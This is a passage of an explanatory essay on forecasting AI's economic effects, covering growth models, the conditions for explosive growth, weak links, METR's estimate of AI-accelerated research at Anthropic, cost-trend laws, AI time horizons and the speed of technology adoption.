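Garfinkel's 50% estimate has no deadline, so the jump could come in 2040 or in the year 9000. Turning the estimate into a forecast for this century requires choosing how to measure the time between jumps. In calendar years, two jumps in the 12,000 years since 10,000 BCE is one every 6,000 years, which gives less than a 2% chance per century.

Christiano would count doublings of output instead, because a larger economy gets more done in a year. World output has doubled about fifteen and a half times since 10,000 BCE, and growth has jumped twice, or roughly once every eight doublings. At 3% growth the economy doubles a little over four times in a century, so the chance of a jump in that time is slightly more than 40%. That is about 25 times the chance we get by counting calendar years, using the same two jumps. Counting doublings seems more sensible if growth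 comes from people having ideas, just as person-years measure inventive effort better than calendar years do. It would be a poor choice if the jumps came from rare accidents of geography or politics.

Recent decades are stronger evidence against the smooth curve than against jumps. *Hyperbolic growth* quotes an objection that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate has fallen from about 6% to 3.5%. With *B* at 0.55, three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate, to almost 20%. But if jumps come about once every eight doublings, three doublings would most likely pass without one.

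All of these estimates rest on very few events. Farming began separately in several parts of the world, and Garfinkel's essay gathers radiocarbon studies suggesting that population surged in different regions at different times, often followed by stagnation or decline. If the dates are reliable, these surges are several partly independent examples of growth speeding up, which is better evidence than one global average. But Garfinkel gives about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for this purpose, and Christiano doesn't trust them. Roodman considered testing his model on separate continents but decided the data were too poor.

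Industry arose only once and then spread, so there is no second case to compare it with. The dozens of data points in these models mostly record what happened between accelerations. More of them would narrow the error bars on a curve without showing how much time usually passes before the next acceleration.

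## Why has growth been steady since the nineteenth century, and which record should count?

Growth has not accelerated in the best-measured part of economic history. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, estimates that income per head in the leading economies has grown about 2% a year since 1900. At that rate, income per head is now about twelve times its 1900 level. Economists often study income per head in these countries because world output also rises when populations grow and poor countries catch up, and neither requires new inventions.

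In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), summarised on the blog Conversable Economist, the economist Charles Jones accepts that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term. He cites American income per head, which has followed a trend of 2% annual growth since 1870, through the arrival of electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet. Some of these inventions made research more productive, yet none changed the long-run growth rate. Nor did growth take off as computers improved, although someone who had foreseen the improvement in 1970 might reasonably have expected it to. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s.

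Steady growth since the nineteenth century is good evidence against expecting a powerful new technology to speed up the whole economy within a few years. It is weaker evidence about a technology that could replace researchers, because no earlier technology did that.

### Ideas get harder to find

Keeping growth at 2% has taken more and more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared the pace of progress in several fields with the number of researchers working on it. By 2014, keeping up the two-year doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. There were about 21 doublings over that period, so each needed, on average, roughly 14% more researchers than the one before.

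A short equation describes this balance:

growth rate of technology = *c* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is the amount of research and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With *λ* at 1, the chip figures imply a *β* of about 0.2. Bloom and colleagues estimate a *β* of about 3 for the whole American economy, so each time technology doubles, the next 1% of progress takes about eight times as much research.

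In this equation, growth stays steady only if research expands just fast enough to offset its rising difficulty. Davidson points out that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last eighty years, while income per head has grown at a constant rate. He considers stagnation highly plausible because growth should slow if population growth slows and fewer people become researchers. Forecasters who expect another century of 2% growth are assuming that people or AI will keep supplying more research.

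### How the feedback broke

Those who start from the record of millennia explain the steady period by a break in Kremer's feedback between population and invention. Davidson thinks the break came in about 1880, when people in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they got richer. Extra output no longer produced extra inventors, so growth stopped accelerating. Slate Star Codex's *1960* gives much the same explanation, but dates the break to around 1960 for the world as a whole. Machines partly made up for the missing people, but they couldn't invent anything. As Karnofsky argued, AI that could do research would restore the feedback.

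This account explains both the ancient acceleration and the modern steadiness, but the timing fits only loosely. World population growth kept speeding up until the 1960s, so for most of a century the number of potential inventors grew at an increasing rate while income per head in the leading economies grew steadily. Defenders can reply that few of those extra people had the schooling or equipment to do research. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the number of people then matters only when other conditions are right.

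### When would growth explode?

Davidson defines *explosive growth* as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year. At that rate, about ten times the present one, the world economy would double in less than three years.

Whether AI could cause it depends on how much additional research each improvement in technology pays for or makes possible. Suppose that *R* grows in proportion to *A*^*φ*, so a 1% improvement in technology leads to *φ*% more research. Putting this into the equation above gives

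growth rate of technology ∝ *A*^(*λφ* − *β*)

so growth accelerates without limit if *λφ* > *β*. In words, each advance has to speed up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next advance. The exponent *λφ* − *β* does the same job as *B* in Roodman's equation. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) examine when automated research would produce explosive growth. The version here is the simplest case, with a single technology.

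The condition is hard to meet for the whole economy. If a society spends a fixed share of its income on AI researchers and their price never changes, doubling its income buys twice as much research. With *β* at 3, it needs eight times as much to keep growth steady, so growth slows. But computing has become much cheaper. A 100-million-fold improvement in about fifty years is about 400,000-fold in the 35 years that income takes to double. If research needed only computing, the condition would hold easily. Research also needs laboratories, trials and, so far, people, so whether the condition holds depends on how much of the work machines can take over.

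The condition looks much easier to meet within computing. With *β* at 0.2, each doubling of chip density would need to produce only about 14% more research to keep the pace steady, and anything above that would speed it up. So the feedback could start in AI development long before it affects the rest of the economy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and that this could produce years of advances in months or less.

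William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse extend the argument to technology in general in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), arguing that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. If incomes kept pace, a century of 2% annual growth compressed into ten years would make people about seven times richer. Growth would be 22% a year, which is extraordinary but still below Davidson's threshold.

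*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth when AI can effectively replace human labour in most or all tasks. This supports Davidson, who, the paper reports, tentatively gave explosive growth this century a 30% chance, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI.

Economists asked to forecast growth have been far more conservative. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, all the experts were at least 90% confident that growth in income per head would average less than 5% a year until 2100, and their mean estimate for the world was 2.1%. But the survey showed them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000, when growth was steady, and didn't mention advanced AI, so it is not surprising that they expected steady growth to continue.

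### The tasks that machines can't do

Jones expects modest effects mainly because production has *weak links*. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals turned brittle in the cold, and the quality of its other parts made no difference. Similarly, tasks that AI can't do could hold back the whole economy. If AI made all software free, people would want more of it, but they would still need houses, food and electricity, and software is only about 2% of the American economy.

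In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by just 19%. A standard formula gives the same figure under one assumption about how easily people can substitute one kind of good for another. If AI does a share *s* of the economy's work in unlimited amounts at no cost, output is multiplied by

(1 − *s*)^(−*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

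where *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, is a number below 1 in a world with weak links. The closer it is to 0, the less the free goods help.

| Share of work that becomes free | Output multiplied by, if *σ* = 0.2 | If *σ* = 0.5 | If *σ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 2 | 16 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 10 | 10,000 |

Jones's 19% gain in output corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks (*σ*) of 0.2. If the economy took twenty years to reach that gain, AI would add less than one percentage point a year to growth. But the same automation would double output if *σ* were 0.5 and multiply it by sixteen if *σ* were 0.8. Nobody has observed what *σ* would be in an economy where machines do all the thinking.

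The calculation also describes a one-off gain, but free cognitive labour would include researchers, who could work on robots, cheaper energy and whatever else was still scarce. The weak-links argument is therefore a strong answer to people who expect explosive growth just because AI makes existing work cheap, but a weaker answer to Davidson, whose argument is about research.

But research has weak links too. Suppose a new drug takes eight years, three for thinking and design and five for trials. An AI that thought infinitely fast would cut the total to five years, making progress only 1.6 times as fast. In a 2017 paper, Philippe Aghion, Charles Jones and Benjamin Jones, who later commented on Davidson's report, argued more generally that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. This helps explain why computers didn't speed up growth.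 As computing got cheaper, people spent most of their money on other things, so even very rapid progress in computing applied only to a small part of the economy.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs that growth was no longer steady. If information technology can replace most other inputs, its share of spending should rise as its price falls, productivity growth should speed up, and a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital instead of workers. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate today's AI systems, so the tests are now more useful as a list of things to watch than as evidence about whether a singularity is near.

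### A rate that cannot last for millennia

Holden Karnofsky objects that the steady record is very short. In *This Can't Go On* (2021) he calculated that if the economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 10⁷⁰ times its present size. There are probably fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms in the galaxy, so each atom would have to support an economy larger than today's world economy. Economic output measures value, and people can create more value without using more matter. That loosens the limit a great deal, but it's hard to believe that it loosens it this much.

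Karnofsky is right that 2% growth can't be permanent, but his argument doesn't show when it will end, or whether growth will then speed up or slow down. Growing 2% a year would make the economy only about four times larger by 2100 and about fifty times larger after two centuries, both far below the limit. Eight thousand years is also an odd horizon for forecasting AI, because steady growth could last another ten lifetimes and still look brief on that scale.

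The period of steady growth covers about 1% of the time since 10,000 BCE, but roughly a third of all the doublings of world output. Measuring history in doublings, as Christiano does, therefore gives this period more weight than counting years does.

Davidson compromises by trusting the recent record more for near-term forecasts, because its data are newer and better, and giving the long record more weight for forecasts further ahead. This is sensible if one knows nothing about the cause of either trend. But if the feedback explanation is right, how far ahead the forecast looks matters less than whether machines can do research. Growth could accelerate within a decade if they can, and otherwise could stay at 2% for a century.

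### Has the feedback begun?

The most direct evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's index of benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and thinks that most of it came from AI helping with the research.

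METR's best guess for AI's share is around 80%, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this very uncertain. The true speed-up could be from 1.3-fold to threefold. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up is only 1.4-fold when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration AI caused.

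Progress can speed up for other reasons too. Epoch AI compared four measures of AI capability since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. They came from a change in how developers build models, which could have happened without any AI doing research. Reasoning models had already appeared during METR's comparison period, so they can't easily account for all of the later speed-up at Anthropic.

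The result surprised some well-informed people. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. If they were even roughly right, though, the difference between a twelvefold gain for individual employees and a twofold speedup for the company as a whole would be a good example of weak links.

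A single doubling in speed doesn't show that *λφ* is greater than *β*. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast and continues at that pace, the feedback has produced a jump, like one of Hanson's growth modes. An explosion requires the speed to keep rising, from twice the old rate to four times and then eight, without a matching increase in staff and computing power from outside. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in that conclusion.

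The wider economy shows much less. The latest American GDP growth figure, 4.3%, is an annual rate (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The economy grew by 1.1% in those three months, and statisticians raised their first estimate of the annual rate from 3.4% largely because of new data on software prices (The Rio Times, 2026, *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%*). Growth was only 0.2% at an annual rate in the last quarter of 2025, so one strong quarter means little.

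AI contributed to the strong quarter partly because companies were paying to build it. Business spending on equipment grew at an annual rate of 21.8%, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). An American-made server counts towards GDP as soon as a company buys it, even if it never makes anyone more productive.

Output per hour worked is therefore a better test. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that increase for the year to the third quarter of 2026. The preliminary figure for the quarter alone was 3.6% at an annual rate, but it came out before the large revision to GDP and may change. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts growth at 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The improvement is real, but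 it began before the current AI boom and only brings productivity growth back to about its historical average.

One of Nordhaus's signs does point towards automation. Workers' share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But the share had already fallen a long way before companies used much AI, so we can't tell from the new low how much AI contributed.

Both sides can accept these figures. Those who expect an explosion think it will start in AI research and reach the rest of the economy later, while Jones expects AI to improve quickly and growth to stay modest for a decade or two.

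### What would change each side's mind?

People who trust the steady record should change their minds if growth in the leading economies rises well above 2% and stays there. A small rise would take a long time to confirm, because American income per head typically grows about two percentage points faster or slower than average in any one year. The error in a ten-year average is therefore about 2/√10, or 0.6 points. If growth rose from 2% to 3%, it would take about sixteen years for the error to shrink to half the increase. A jump to 10% would be obvious within a year or two, unless it was a recovery from a slump.

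GDP would therefore be a poor early warning. A better sign would be the speed of AI research doubling a second and third time at several companies, with evidence that lets outsiders separate AI's contribution from that of extra computing power. Progress would also have to spread to work with slow physical steps, such as drug trials and construction. Jones's argument would be in doubt if these steps got much faster, or if AI's share of spending kept rising as its price fell, because that would suggest that AI can replace the weak links.

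The strongest evidence against the feedback returning would be AI systems doing nearly all research work while technology advances no faster than before. If progress at Anthropic levelled off at its present speed, that would count against an explosion in AI research, though less decisively if the company had deliberately slowed down or run short of chips. Steady 2% growth over the next ten years would be strong evidence against the feedback theory if machines could do most research by then, but weak evidence if they couldn't, since the theory predicts no acceleration until they can.

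## How fast do single technologies improve and spread, and where does AI fall?

Growth of 2% a year is an average over products that improve at very different speeds. The cost of computer memory fell by about 36% a year for decades, while coal, adjusted for inflation, cost about as much in 2015 as in 1890. Extrapolating progress in AI means assuming that it will keep improving roughly as it has so far, and records of other technologies show how often similar assumptions have held for them.

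### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip company Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling every two years or so. In its general form, *Moore's law* holds that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage every year:

cost = *p*₀ × e^(−*at*)

Here *p*₀ is the cost at the start, *t* is the number of years since then and *a* is the rate of improvement. *Wright's law*, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes, ties cost to experience instead of time:

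cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

In this formula, *x* is the total number of units manufacturers have made, and *B* and *w* are constants. Every doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) notes that the law can also describe speed or quality, with performance rising in proportion to *x*^*w*.

Suppose a battery costs $100 and *w* is 0.32, so that each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. If total production doubles every two years, the battery will cost $80 after two years, $64 after four and $51 after six. Moore's law with a 10.6% annual fall in cost gives the same figures. The two laws give different predictions only when the growth rate of total production changes. If factories start doubling the total every year, Wright's law predicts a cost of $26 after six years, while Moore's law still predicts $51.

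In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four rival formulas on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

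The laws perform so similarly because production of almost everything in the sample grew exponentially, as in the battery example. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also finds that when one law's forecast is badly off, the other's usually is too. This makes it hard to tell whether experience causes costs to fall. The Model T Ford followed Wright's law quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010). American milk is much weaker evidence for the law. Milk became about 2% cheaper every year for 78 years, but total production grew so slowly that it would take a century to double. Wright's law fits these figures only if each doubling cuts the cost by more than 80%. It seems more likely that dairy farmers benefited from advances made elsewhere.

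### How far ahead these trends can be trusted

Forecasts get much less accurate the further ahead they go. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range from 0.4 to 11 cents.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why the errors grow. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk that drifts downwards. Each year's cost starts from the previous year's, so a bad year does lasting damage instead of being made up later. If *K* is the size of a typical yearly shock, the expected squared error of a forecast *τ* years ahead, based on *m* years of past changes, is roughly

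*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks adding up. The second comes from error in estimating the trend, and it grows faster because that error repeats every year. For a five-year forecast, the expression in brackets is 5.8 with thirty years of data and 13.3 with three years, so the typical error is about one and a half times as large with the shorter record.

They checked this with more than 6,000 forecasts reaching up to twenty years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because years of unusually fast or slow improvement tend to come in runs. Technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast when the forecast looked more than eleven years ahead.

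The differences between technologies were enormous.

| Technology | Years of data | Fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 17 months |
| Solar panels | 34 | 10% | 7 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | 2% | 35 years |

Costs fell by 30% a year or more for only five of the 53 technologies tested: DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, computer memory and laser diodes. For each of the other 48, costs fell by less than 12% a year. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable, with a typical yearly shock about three-quarters as large as the yearly improvement.

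Farmer and Lafond's sample favors technologies that improved. They started with 66 cases and left out 13 that were not clearly improving, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. They also used whatever data they could find, and people rarely keep price records for products that fail. Their results are a fair guide to how an established trend continues, but they don't show how often a new technology establishes such a trend.

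### Sudden jumps

A technology can also suddenly improve much faster than before. The research group AI Impacts searched history for such jumps, hoping to learn whether AI might jump in the same way. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier pace. If a record has been rising by 2 units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five years and is 95 years ahead of the earlier trend.

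The group examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly put a technology at least a hundred years ahead of its previous trend. About a third of the trends contained such a jump, which the researchers treat as a rough upper limit because they had picked trends that looked likely to contain one. On average, each trend had about one such jump per thousand years.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events and their possible causes. Explosives became about four times as powerful per kilogram over a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons multiplied that power by more than two thousand. Nuclear weapons used a new source of energy and needed a minimum mass of material to work at all. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years,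 but none had been able to fly far enough to cross, so the transatlantic speed record reflected none of those improvements until that flight. The Wrights' aeroplane, at about 30 miles an hour, would have been only six years ahead of the liners if it could have made the crossing.

The size of a jump in technology depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, the steamship in Butler's letter, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship sizes, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which also fits the earlier ships. The hyperbolic trend implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, but apparently nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

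AI Impacts found no jump in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018 that equaled ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. It also found none for AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, although the earlier trend covered only two years. These results are less reassuring than they look, because measuring jumps in years of progress hides large ones in anything already improving quickly. If an ability doubles every 3.6 months, a thousandfold increase overnight equals only three years of progress, too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump.

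### Where AI falls

The 3.6-month figure is an estimate from METR, the group that studied Anthropic's internal data. It concerns AI's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to an AI. The AI succeeds less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results and takes the task length at which the curve passes 50% as the AI's horizon.

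METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the best models had a horizon of about an hour and that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of up to 27 hours for the best public models, using new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months takes nearly five doublings, or one about every four months, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

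Algorithmic efficiency fits into Farmer and Lafond's table of costs more easily than a time horizon does. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that it improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by 83% a year and halves in less than five months. Even the cost of DNA sequencing took twice as long to halve. The sixfold estimate leaves out cheaper chips and the growth of training computation, which also make models better.

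By either measure AI is improving faster than any of the 53 technologies, but its record is much shorter than most of theirs. METR's series covers seven years, and the faster doubling covers only about the last three. The estimate by Ho and colleagues also draws mostly on about three years of models. Rates measured over short intervals tend to be high, as they are for arrowheads and finches, and no one knows yet whether AI can sustain its rate for 38 years, as transistors sustained theirs.

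If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles 16.7 times in five years and grows about 100,000-fold. A 27-hour horizon would become 2.8 million hours, or 1,400 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would double 8.6 times in five years and reach about five years of work. The two forecasts differ by a factor of more than 270, and METR's data have supported both doubling times within the past two years. An error of 10% in the 3.6-month figure would change the 1,400 years to about 500 or 5,000, depending on the direction of the error.

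It isn't obvious what a 1,400-year task would be, or how anyone would time a person doing it. METR already has trouble timing people on much shorter tasks. In January METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the rest take. It also said that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

These problems affect the horizons more than the pace. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error that large would shift a forecast by only about four months. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR used stronger people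 to time the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Going from a one-hour horizon to two hours may be a larger or smaller advance than going from 100 hours to 200. If Lewis is right, the exponential curve measures growth in task length but not how fast AI is getting more capable in general.

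### From test tasks to real work

Time horizons are measured mostly on tasks that a computer can score. Developers can train models on such tasks by trial and error, and Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which have many of them. For its November update, METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the rate of improvement is harder to measure.

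Companies' own records give a more direct view. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of about three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

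In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam takes figures like these as proof that the time-horizon chart badly overstates what AI can do at work. He also says the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the chart would suggest. He is right that the chart overstates what AI can do at work, but it is less clear that progress there is slower. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. At a fixed success rate, then, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had started giving them easier work. If the tasks AI can handle at work are a tenth as long as those it can handle in tests, but both lengths grow at the same pace, then AI's performance at work is only about a year behind its performance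 in tests.

### How fast technologies spread

An AI that can do a job has no effect until people use it. Past technologies spread at very different speeds, as these approximate American dates show. The first two rows are based on households and the third on adults.

| Technology | Available to the public | Half of Americans had it | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 1925 | 43 |
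| Cars | 1896 | Late 1920s | About 30 |
| Internet | 1991 | 2000 | 9 |

The start date matters a lot. The internet's row starts when the World Wide Web opened to the public. If it started in 1969, when distant computers were first linked, the internet would have taken as long as the car.

ChatGPT spread faster than any of them. It came out in November 2022, had 100 million weekly users within a year, and had more than 800 million by October 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives the company's total as 1.2 billion, about one person in seven. The internet didn't reach that many people until about 2006, fifteen years after the Web opened. But ChatGPT reached people who already had a phone and a connection, whereas the internet needed cables and computers, and electricity needed power stations and wiring.

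In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks forecasters go wrong by confusing processes that run at different speeds. A research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. For example, researchers published the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, but neural networks took over image recognition only in 2012. Hype about an idea can come and go within a year or two. A good software product typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. In 1987 Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway, and robot taxis are still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco. He argues that technologies have always needed more than fifty years of large-scale use to reshape the economy.

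ChatGPT is a clear exception to the twenty-year figure but a weaker one to the fifty-year figure, because asking a chatbot for advice is much easier than rebuilding a business around it. The Tribune's *AI growth outpacing infrastructure, organisational change, creating new bottlenecks* summarises a McKinsey survey in which 89% of organisations were using AI somewhere in their business in 2026, but only 46% had got beyond trying it out. Outside a small group of high performers, about a quarter had redesigned their work around it. Electric motors similarly brought factories their largest gains only after owners rearranged the buildings to suit them.

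When a reader suggested that AI might shorten these periods, Brooks replied that people always think this time is different. His warning is fair, but AI could spread faster than electric motors did because AI agents can do some of the work of fitting software to a business, whereas a motor could not help redesign the factory. Use is growing extremely fast among people who know the tools well. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. Those researchers are probably among the keenest users anywhere, so their usage shows how fast adoption can be but doesn't predict its speed in a hospital or a law firm.

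### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the case for slow change into a general view of AI. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate, superintelligent species. They expect effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, since the word has misled many readers. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the spread of those products, and they expect the later stages to hold back AI's effects even if the inventions come quickly.

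In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the view he shares with Kapoor holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that speeds up its own improvement. He argues that even then, no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everybody out of work. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list several essays, including one from June on why AI won't replace software engineers and one from August that argues, based on two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

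METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly with AI's help. This is some evidence that the condition is beginning to matter. It doesn't refute the view, because a faster laboratory does not make a hospital or ministry reorganise faster. But the condition makes the view hard to test unless its defenders say how much acceleration would count as a break.

### More code, but few more releases

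AI's effects should appear first in software, because agents are good at programming and software costs almost nothing to copy. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share later undone did not rise.

Much less of the extra code reaches users. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. A gap like this would arise if writing code were a little over a third of the work behind a release and the rest took as long as before. For a release that used to take 100 hours, coding would fall from 36 hours to 13, and the total would fall to 77. Somebody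 still has to decide what to build, review it, test it and find people who want it. Jones expects these weak links to hold back the whole economy, and they appear even in software, the industry best placed to avoid them.

A forecast about AI therefore needs to specify which event it is predicting. "AI will do most programming by 2030" could mean that an agent will be able to do most programming tasks, that most firms will use agents for those tasks, or that the world will have far more useful software as a result. The first could come true decades before the last. Time horizons are evidence about when AI will be able to do the work, but only records of use and output can show how long adoption and the resulting growth in useful software will take.

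## Does evolution's slowness show that intelligence is hard to build?

Time horizons and adoption figures show how fast AI is improving and spreading, but not how hard the remaining abilities are to build. Evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence, so some researchers have used its timetable as evidence about that difficulty.

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Rodney Brooks (1990) used the pace of evolution to judge which parts of intelligence are hard to build. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. Writing was invented less than 5,000 years ago. Because moving and sensing took most of evolution's time, he thought they were the hard part. He concluded that language, expert knowledge and reasoning are all fairly simple once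 a creature can move around and sense its surroundings well enough to survive.

On these dates, humans have existed for less than a thousandth of the history of life. But much of the remaining time went into the evolution of the chemistry and structure of single cells, which people building robots don't have to reinvent. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old.

Brooks also mentioned that the same dates could support the opposite conclusion. Evolution sped up once symbols appeared, so symbols might be the key invention, and AI researchers could start with them and skip the rest. He rejected this because robots that planned with symbols worked less well than his, which reacted directly to what they sensed. That comparison was better evidence than the dates, which fit either reading.

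### Ten million times faster

Another roboticist, Hans Moravec, used evolution to explain why computers were so good at arithmetic and so bad at seeing. He argued in *Rise of the Robots* (1999) that animals that could not recognise things or find their way died, so hundreds of millions of years of selection made brains very good at both. Arithmetic made no difference to survival, so people do it slowly and awkwardly, and machines beat them easily.

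Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, also estimated how fast machines were catching up. He matched the number of neurons in large nervous systems with the number of bits of memory in common large computers.

| Neurons or bits | Animals | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred | 570 million years ago | 1940 |
| 100,000 | 470 million years ago | 1955 |
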